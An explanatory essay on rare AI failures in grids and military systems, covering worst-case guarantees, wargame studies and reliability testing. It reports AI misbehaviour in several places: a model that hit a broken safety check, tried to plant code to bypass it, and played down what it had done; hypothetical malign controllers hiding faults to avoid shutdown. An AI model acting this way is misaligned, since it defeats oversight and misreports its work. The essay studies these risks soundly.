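# Rare AI failures in critical deployments: can worst-case guarantees replace testing?

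## What separates average-case safety from worst-case safety?

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning system by its average score on examples it was not trained on. This works well enough for software that sorts photographs or drafts letters, because a bad answer does little harm and somebody can correct it. But it works badly for software that runs a power grid or directs military units, where a single command can do irreversible damage. Such a system could have an excellent average score and still be unfit for use because of one failure that no test produced.

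Average-case safety concerns how a system typically behaves, while worst-case safety concerns the most harmful thing it will do in any situation it might face. Researchers have good tools for measuring and improving average-case safety, but their tools for the worst case are much weaker. The main difficulty is rare failures, which are harmful behaviours so improbable in any one decision that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them.

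### Averages, floors and shifting inputs

A system's input distribution is the set of situations it meets, each with its probability. For a power grid controller, one input might be all the sensor readings at a given second. Most of the distribution is ordinary weekday demand, but it also includes a solar storm during a heatwave, with a tiny probability. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from the distribution leads to harmful behaviour.

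Training aims to minimise a model's average loss, where the loss is a number for how bad an answer is. In the notation of *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), the ideal model h minimises E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where x is an input, y is the right answer, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the input distribution. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so engineers minimise the mean loss over a finite sample instead.

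Rare failures barely change an average score. If each decision is scored between 0 and 1, a model that fails completely once in a million decisions loses at most 0.000001 from its average. Penalizing catastrophes much more heavily helps only if the sample contains one, and at that rate a sample of a hundred thousand decisions most likely won't.

Guaranteeing a minimum standard of behaviour means limiting the maximum loss instead of the average. A partial step is to take each training input, consider every small change δ within an allowed set, and count only the worst resulting loss: E[sup ℓ(h(x+δ), y)], where "sup" is the largest value over all the allowed changes. This measures the worst case around each example but still averages across examples. Robey and colleagues point out that training this way tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that for some classes of model no finite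 amount of data is enough. Their compromise ignores a small chosen share of the changes around each example, and they show that it needs no more data than ordinary training. They tested it on image classifiers, in one case requiring correct answers on 99% of the changes, which is little evidence of how it would perform at a tolerance of one in a billion.

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It especially undermines claims about rare failures. For example, a controller might always fail in one odd combination of events that makes up a billionth of the test distribution, giving it a failure probability of one in a billion. If a change in the climate or the market makes that combination a thousandth of what the controller meets, the failure probability rises to one in a thousand, even though the controller hasn't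 changed. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton says his main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is that they can increase a lot under distributional shift.

### A working definition

"Minimal acceptable distributional safety" can be defined precisely as a minimum standard of behaviour that a system maintains across the situations it may meet in use, though the term is not established. This standard comes in two forms.

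- **Exact form.** For every input x in a stated set S, the system's behaviour is acceptable. A justified claim of this kind is a worst-case guarantee.
- **Probabilistic form.** When inputs come from a stated distribution D, the probability of unacceptable behaviour is at most p, for some stated and very small p. A justified claim of this kind is a probabilistic guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes the second form as P_D(C(M(x))) ≤ p, where M(x) is the model's output on x and C picks out catastrophic outputs. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, and the probability includes that randomness. The exact form requires every output the model could choose to be acceptable.

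A worst-case guarantee over the input set S does not cover inputs outside S, and an average-case bound under the input distribution D may be useless once the inputs shift away from D.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in setting a very low minimum standard for acceptable behavior. A system may make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting. On this view, a system is good enough if it always meets this standard and also performs well on average. Critical infrastructure needs a stricter standard. An honest mistake that blacks out a region has to count as unacceptable, and a controller that does nothing may cause such a blackout. Acceptable behavior should therefore exclude any catastrophic failure, whatever its cause.

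In one respect, the worst-case floor is a tougher version of the average-case target. A commenter on a post about worst-case thinking notes that the lowest value of a score can never exceed its mean, so any system that is acceptable in its worst case is acceptable on average. However, a system can be acceptable on average and still fall below the floor in its worst case. The same discussion distinguishes clearing the floor from having the best worst case available, since even the best available may be terrible.

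### Low stakes and the regret bound

Worst-case performance hardly matters in what Christiano calls a low-stakes situation, where no small number of decisions is worth caring about. Only average behaviour over long periods counts, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Distributional shift does much less harm here. The system does poorly for a while in the new conditions, but its engineers retrain it on data from those conditions, and it recovers before anything irreversible happens.

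A setting is low-stakes only if no AI system can corrupt its own training, or take resources out of human hands, faster than people can correct it. Christiano grants that even a low-stakes world could go wrong in thousands of tiny pieces, none of which humans understand. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can cause irreversible harm before people can correct the system, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the aim there as avoiding worst-case failures.

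Christiano states the low-stakes goal as a bound on regret, which is the total value lost by running the actual system instead of an aligned one (roughly, a comparably capable system that does what its designers want). Regret should be at most O(ρk√T).

- T is the total number of decisions.
- ρ is a cap on how much a single decision can matter: the largest possible gap in expected value between two outputs at one step, supposing the system behaves well at every later step.
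- k is the latency, the number of decisions that go by before a model trained on today's data is in use.
- O(...) means "at most some constant times this".

The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks as the system stays in use. The amounts below are illustrative, with the constant set to 1.

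| System | ρ | k | T | ρk | Bound ρk√T | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-drafting assistant | $1 | 100 | 1 million | $100 | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| The same, in longer use | $1 | 100 | 100 million | $100 | $1 million | 1 cent |
| Grid controller | $10 billion | 100 | 1 million | $1 trillion | $1 quadrillion | $1 billion |

The bound is informative for the assistant and improves with use. It also holds for the controller, but is too loose to be useful. A controller that caused a ten-billion-dollar blackout on each of its first hundred decisions would lose a trillion dollars and still satisfy the bound. Lowering the controller's bound to one dollar per decision would take 10²⁴ decisions, or about thirty million billion years at one per second.

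Even in low-stakes use, the bound depends on assumptions. Christiano assumes a perfect objective, so that training rewards exactly what people value. The standard proof also needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill steps lead to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have a convex loss, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them, on heuristic grounds and because the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory.

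A bound on total regret also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) points out that, for learning systems generally, one can often prove a limit on the number of mistakes but say very little about their timing, so they may come at the worst moment. Each counted mistake can also involve many bad decisions. If people review a random 1% of decisions, the learner makes on average 99 bad ones before one is reviewed and corrected, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions. If developers train a system for a month and then release a frozen version, they have no such guarantee, because the proof requires continued feedback. The system may repeat the same error indefinitely. This seems important for infrastructure, where operators have good reasons to dislike software that changes after approval.

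*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how carefully a deployment must be restricted to keep the stakes low. It sketches a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends out one paper before its operators reset everything. Training continues throughout to keep the share of wrong outputs from drifting above a small number ε. Since the developers cannot know which errors will remain, the safety case treats each one as the worst possible error and claims that the setting can tolerate them. Buhl and colleagues say that the claim about drift fails in high-stakes use. Retraining after an error doesn't help if that error was catastrophic,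 so the developer would need some guarantee in advance, especially against a model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards.

### Benign and malign failures

If a floor has to hold in advance, the kind of failure it must exclude matters. Christiano divides failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system performs badly in a new situation that it cannot handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure like a security hole. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, a grid controller fails benignly if it misreads an unfamiliar fault and trips the wrong lines, and malignly if it conceals a fault so that its operators will not switch it off.

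He thinks worst-case guarantees are needed only against malign failures, because these systematically push events away from what humans value and are dangerous even without any other hazardous technology or situation. Benign failures can be very harmful, but they do not have this systematic effect, and he doubts that anyone could eliminate them in the worst case. He is more hopeful about malign failures, partly because the requirement is narrow. A model can get some hard judgements wrong as long as it avoids actions such as disabling the people who oversee it, and it can avoid these by a wide margin. A strong enough overseer could plausibly recognise such an action on seeing it.

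His other argument is that gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss, can build intelligence only into parts of a model that do something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so the parts that produce it should already be active on training data, where an inspector could look for them. He suggests adversarial training, verification and transparency as approaches, and describes all three as very difficult.

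The two kinds can overlap. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts human preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small, innocent error in the prediction then gives a powerful search the wrong goal.

A bigger problem with applying the division to critical deployments is that it suits concerns about humanity losing control to AI systems, while a grid operator also has to worry about ordinary incompetence. Christiano accepts that in high-stakes situations benign failures may threaten human survival, as human incompetence may. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from run to run. The effect of model size on variance's share of the errors differed between experiments, and they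 conclude that size alone seems unlikely to eliminate variance. They expect AI systems to cause some industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but to be less likely to pursue wrong goals consistently. This evidence is only suggestive, because they measured the make-up of errors rather than how often one-in-a-million failures occur. But if they are right, the failures that Christiano considers impossible to rule out are the more likely kind in infrastructure.

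### Reasons for assuming the worst

People think about worst cases for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse these reasons, and admits to having done so himself.

The strongest reason to plan for the worst case is that something is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a hostile AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, it will probably find one that they miss. The danger remains even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating, because the AI is selecting for those actions. A different reason is that most of the options are bad and one will come up more or less by chance, in which case the risk depends on how many of them are bad. Shlegeris applies this second reason to training, arguing that gradient descent is not optimising for a dangerous model, so if half the models it might find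 were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be a half. Once a dangerous model exists, however, blocking only some of the ways it could get through training achieves very little.

Other reasons to plan for the worst case don't depend on expecting it. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may still focus on the bad scenarios, since extra effort changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely. Sometimes a project could fail in a hundred unlikely ways, and it is worth someone's time to prevent them one by one. Shlegeris also lists people's tendency to plan too optimistically. Mary Phuong, whom he credits, reduces all this to two questions: when should you believe that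 things will go badly, and when should you only focus your efforts on the cases where they do?

The distinction helps an operator choose between the two forms of the floor. For hazards such as storms and worn transformers, which are not aimed at a controller's weak point, a small failure probability under a well-measured distribution may be enough. An intruder, an enemy force or a scheming model looks for an input that makes the controller fail, so how rarely that input occurred in the past is a poor guide to the risk. The operator then needs the exact form, which covers every input the opponent could bring about.

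It is unclear whether anyone can provide a worst-case guarantee. One commenter in the discussion of Shlegeris's post expects that most worst-case assumptions make machine-learning problems impossible. Another replies that it depends on the goal. Nobody can promise accurate predictions in the worst case, but a robot that never deliberately kills its owner may be a sensible goal, though nobody yet knows whether it is feasible. Another option is to assume the worst about some features of the environment and rely on statistics for the others. A grid operator, for example, might assume the worst about tampered sensor readings but use statistics for the weather. One participant who had published a method of this kind, with as few statistical assumptions as possible, reported that even those few were unreasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice.

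## Why do rare failures matter when a system controls infrastructure or military units?

Rare failures matter more in critical systems partly because each one does more damage, but the number of decisions, the number of copies in use and the presence of enemies also matter. Two imaginary systems help separate these effects. One opens and closes switches and sets the output of power stations across a regional grid. The other is an air-defence network that labels aircraft on radar as friendly or hostile and orders missile batteries to fire at those it labels hostile. Suppose each system makes a million decisions a day, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm.

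### A million decisions a day

If a system makes n decisions a day and each has a probability p of failing, it will average np failures a day. For a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, that is one failure a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is about 63%. About 26% of days would bring two or more.

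The expected number of failures, np, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when np is far below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to explain why rare harmful outputs matter, but it treats the chance of at least one failure as roughly np. With these figures, that approximation would put the chance of a failure each day at 100%.

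At a million decisions a day, the failure probability has to be extremely low before a quiet year becomes likely.

| Failure probability per decision | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 365 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.37 | 0.1% | 31% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0004 | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

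An operator who wanted to be 99% sure of ten years without a failure would need a failure probability of about 2.7 in a trillion.

Because a language model's answers are partly random, a controller built on one could handle a situation correctly in testing and then mishandle the same situation in use. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests, including one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. An automated judge classified the answers, and over that many tries even occasional mistakes by the judge would inflate the count.

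### Harm that spreads and cannot be undone

When a grid controller wrongly disconnects a power line, the electricity shifts at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads one of them, its protective equipment disconnects it too, which pushes still more power onto the others. A region can lose power this way within minutes. Grid operators normally plan so that losing any single major component will not start such a cascade, and most isolated bad commands would therefore do little lasting damage. But a bad command might black out a city if the grid is already under strain, as in a summer heatwave, or if the controller issues several bad commands at once.

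Some of that damage is permanent or slow to repair. People can die while the power is off, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace.

An air-defence network leaves little room for correction. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two deadly cases involving the Patriot missile system. In 1991 a software error in a battery's timing system stopped it from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Engineers therefore can't make air defence safe just by having it hold fire when in doubt, because failing to fire can also kill people.

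A wrongful shot can also cascade, because people react to it. If the network destroys a neighbouring country's airliner, that country's forces may retaliate before anyone has found the software fault, and their response will look like the start of an attack.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose the grid company runs three controllers and follows the majority. If they fail independently, each with a probability p of one in a million, the chance that at least two fail on the same decision is about 3p², or three in a trillion. But if they are identical copies that read the same sensors and respond identically, they all fail together, and the chance is one in a million again. The extra controllers still protect against a broken computer, but not against a flaw that all three share.

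If a thousand substations each run different control software, failures will usually happen one at a time, which the grid can survive. If they all run the same software, an odd price signal that reaches every substation could cause a thousand wrong commands in the same second. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to cause a blackout.

Copies of a language model don't always behave identically. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models thousands of multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy, repeating each question five times with the options shuffled. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. This randomness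 keeps copies from agreeing perfectly, but it doesn't make them independent. If an input gives every copy a 30% chance of failing, about 300 out of a thousand copies will fail on it together.

CNAS warns that a single model dominating national security work could become a single point of failure, and recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers. This is sensible, but models from different developers may still share a fault. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from four different companies, each recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs under every condition tested. A buyer who used one of these models to check another would have gained almost nothing on this question.

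Rapid deployment makes shared faults harder to catch. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set a goal of making the newest commercial models available to its forces within 30 days of public release. A flaw in a new model could then reach every unit using that model before anyone has much experience with it.

### Opponents who look for the failing input

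An opponent with a copy of the controller, or a good simulation of it, could try a thousand random inputs a second and would find a one-in-a-million failure after about 17 minutes on average. A smarter search would be faster. The opponent can then use that input whenever they like, and the controller will almost certainly fail.

An attacker might break into a few of the grid's sensors and send readings that make the controller disconnect healthy lines. An enemy air force might find a flight pattern that makes the air-defence network label bombers as friendly. The opponent also chooses the timing. An intruder in the grid can wait for a heatwave, when cascading failures are most likely, and send the same readings to every substation that runs the same software.

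### Rare in ordinary use, common in a crisis

The 63% daily chance of a failure was calculated as if failures were independent, but they may cluster. Suppose the grid controller never fails on ordinary days, but one day in a thousand is an emergency, when each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The overall failure probability per decision is still one in a million. Operators would typically see nearly three years without a failure, then about a thousand failures in a single day.

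Researchers cannot easily observe how an AI system would behave in a real military crisis, so they use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

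By Payne's count, the players used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from an accident rule, which sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe but lesser option, which it described in one case as strictly limited to military targets.

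GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only scenarios without a deadline would have found it almost too restrained, since it lost all of those games against other models.

These numbers are not a reliable forecast of real command decisions, mainly because the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn the player who took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The briefings also gave the leaders personalities, and one was an erratic gambler with a high tolerance for risk. The count of 20 games probably overstates nuclear use, because it covers every action above a certain level, including some threats and moves that the accident rule had made more extreme. Payne acknowledges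 that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. The models also acted alone, with no staff, allies or human superior to object, and Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

By contrast, the study by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (another Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, found that models rarely chose nuclear use. Every model chose it in under 2% of its answers about escalation, although nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect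 real differences in strategy, and they had no human experts answer the same questions. These were single questions with fixed options, so the models had no chance to move gradually towards war over many turns.

All three studies happen to include GPT-5.2. They count different things, so only a rough comparison is fair, but the spread is enormous.

| Setting | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Single multiple-choice questions (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
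| Simulated crisis, no deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Simulated crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Every game |
| Board-game-style prompt, opponent cannot retaliate (Touchent) | 93% to 100% of runs |

A rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2 therefore means little unless the situations are specified. Touchent's study shows that even a change a tester would never think of as a different situation, such as the language used, can matter. When the country it advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. Touchent designed the prompt so that launching was always the winning move and did not mention civilians, so these rates are a poor guide to what a model would recommend with fuller information. But they suggest that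 a model can pass a test in one language and fail the same test in another.

Years of peacetime radar data give little evidence of how the air-defence network will perform on a night with jammed signals, decoys and damaged radars. CNAS makes the same point about conflict in general, where friction, deception and rapid change make unfamiliar situations unusually common.

### Military use and the dispute over reliability

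The grid controller and the air-defence network are imaginary, but armed forces already use general-purpose AI models widely. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the US defence department's generative AI platform, reached 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. People use it for work ranging from office chores to military planning and combat operations. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified defence networks. The January memorandum calls for AI agents that support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target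 to striking it.

How much autonomy to allow AI systems became a public dispute the following month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Claude already helped the department with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But he refused to allow its use in mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He argued that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

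Amodei did not object to such weapons on principle and said they may prove critical to national defence. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the administration was threatening to cancel the company's contract while negotiations continued. In *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, the astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris (2026) recounts that the government later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. She adds that US forces reportedly used Claude during their intervention in Venezuela.

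Amodei did not say how reliable a system would have to be before he would allow its use in an autonomous weapon. The department's memorandum accepts some "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed but sets no limit on how imperfect it can be. Without a numerical threshold for reliability, it is hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

CNAS argues that part of the problem is misalignment, in which a system has learned the wrong goal, much as in Christiano's malign failures. Greater capability usually reduces ordinary mistakes, but it can make a misaligned system more harmful. Such a system can also perform well in testing if the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same actions there. In one experiment that CNAS describes, experimenters trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran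 to the right. An air-defence network might similarly learn that aircraft from a certain direction are hostile because they always were in its training data, and a more capable version would hit those aircraft more accurately.

CNAS also suggests that misalignment may be more likely in military systems, because developers train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work often calls for secrecy, deception and force, but only when properly authorised. The argument is plausible, but CNAS does not measure how often such misalignment occurs, and it notes that researchers have so far seen worse misalignment in experiments than in deployed systems.

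An ordinary equipment outage can also bring out dangerous behaviour. Peiris describes an incident from an Anthropic safety report in which a developer asked the company's most powerful model to move some code. An automated safety check that reviewed the model's commands stopped working, which blocked the task. The model tried 25 different workarounds over roughly 70 steps instead of reporting the outage. It tried to plant code in the developer's personal settings that would have let it bypass the check in later sessions. When the developer asked what it was doing, the model at first played down the files it had created, one of which could run any command without a safety check. Anthropic concluded that the model was only trying to finish its task.

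The developer noticed in time, and the stakes were low. But storms and attacks tend to knock out monitoring equipment when a controller has urgent work, so an outage that is rare in an office would be common in a grid emergency. Peiris is also concerned more broadly that developers check each action separately, while the danger here came from the sequence. If so, operators should measure the probability that a long task as a whole ends in harm, rather than the probability of failure per decision.

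### The costs of keeping humans in charge

Human operators make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count them. Suppose a grid requires a million decisions a day, and human staff would make ten harmful errors per million while the AI controller would make one. Keeping humans in charge for another year would then cause more than three thousand avoidable failures. In air defence, a slow human decision can let a missile through. The January memorandum takes this view of AI in general. It states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, and it lists testing and certification among the obstacles that may be holding the armed forces back. CNAS considers the urgency appropriate but wants much more work on alignment.

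This argument is good when the failures are comparable. But ten scattered mistakes a day by different people may do less harm than a thousand simultaneous mistakes by copies of one program, even if the program makes fewer mistakes overall. Humans also share blind spots, especially if they have the same training and faulty instruments, but they are not exact copies of each other.

Nobody has a good human failure rate to compare with an AI system's for the gravest decisions. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and that the taboo against using them may seem strong partly because of luck, since we only see the crises that ended well. He also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models played a US–China crisis wargame more aggressively than human national security experts did. That is some evidence in favour of the humans, but wargames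 have the same weaknesses as evidence whether the players are people or machines.

Speed is easiest to justify for the office work that makes up part of GenAI.mil's use, because somebody can correct a bad answer the next day. The memorandum applies the same reasoning to combat and calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". That works only if the people who need to learn from a failure survive it and still have something to improve.

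## How rare must a dangerous failure be, and can testing show it?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War did not include a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. Older safety-critical industries do set such limits. The best known comes from civil aviation, which allows each kind of catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can show that a system meets a less strict limit, but a single system would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years to show that it meets this one.

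### Targets in established fields

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is a malfunction, or a combination of malfunctions, that would probably destroy the aircraft. Each such condition may have an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. According to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), this is the approximate numerical value of "extremely improbable" in the European rules for large aeroplanes. Sassofia defines an extremely improbable condition as one that is not expected to happen in the entire working life of all aeroplanes of one type.

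The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this number from an overall objective of less than one accident per ten million hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divides the objective equally among them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that one condition at the maximum permitted rate has about a 10% chance of occurring somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't think this requirement is unreasonable, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

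The number has never covered everything on an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it excludes software faults. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote a warning in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, that following it does not give the software a failure rate. The US regulator, the FAA, also exempts emergency evacuation equipment. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI controller that might face almost any situation seems more like evacuation equipment than like a hydraulic pump.

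IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the probability of failing to act when needed. For equipment in continuous control, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines probability levels by the chance of a mishap over an item's life. Its example figures range from at least one in ten ("frequent") to less than one in a million ("improbable"). An improbable hazard still rates as a medium risk if the mishap would be catastrophic.

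| Standard | What the number counts | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | At most 10⁻⁹ |
| IEC 61508, continuous control | Dangerous failures of a safety function, per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| IEC 61508, action on demand | Failures to act, per demand | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| MIL-STD-882E | Mishaps from a hazard, per item lifetime | Below 10⁻⁶ |

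These units are easy to confuse. If a missile battery operates for 10,000 hours in its life, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per lifetime is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is stricter than the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. For a grid controller that makes a million decisions a day, the aviation limit allows a failure probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.

Littlewood and Strigini mention a safety-critical processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must be below 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousand times lower than the aviation limit. They also observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. Military buyers have to trade protection from the enemy, which depends largely on sophisticated technology, against protection from the system's own faults, which favours simple, conservative designs.

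Nobody appears to have set a comparable number for advanced AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared the methods of five industries but left policymakers to decide how much AI risk is tolerable. They also describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place AI hazards in broad bands of likelihood and severity, on the grounds that there is too little historical data for precise probabilities.

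The five industries are nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. Nuclear operators estimate the yearly chance of core damage from thousands of possible accident sequences. They must also show that the reactor would survive a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off. Banks estimate the probability of large losses, and regulators also make them pass stress tests. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them, and requires facts from observations, measurements or tests instead.

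Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of requirement, and that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. That zero is hard to take literally, because a fixed requirement covers only the accidents on a list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a chain of equipment failures and human errors that this kind of analysis had struggled to predict. Touzet and colleagues accept that AI makes the problem worse, because nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose system or check its parts separately, as engineers do with a reactor.

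### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of p. To do this with 95% confidence, the tester rules out every p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

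(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The test histories that IEC 61508 suggests for existing software follow the same pattern. According to the figures Daniels and Tudor reproduce from the standard, the strictest level of continuous control requires three billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 4.6 billion for 99%.

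| Target per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

These figures are best cases because they assume no failures during the test. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then fix the fault, the program has changed and, strictly speaking, they must start counting again.

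The rule can also be stated in years of operation without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a system has at least a 99% chance of running for ten years without a failure, a tester needs about 300 times that long, or 3,000 years, of failure-free operation. For the grid controller, that is roughly a trillion decisions. A short record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who initially considers every value of p equally likely, then sees a million trials without a failure, should put the chance of another million without one at only about 50%.

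Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars were no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that requires about a hundred deaths. Police-reported crashes are far more common, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars crashed no more often.

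Cars are a relatively easy case. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours of driving, a rate about 270 times the aviation limit for one failure condition.

### Debugging and duplicate programs

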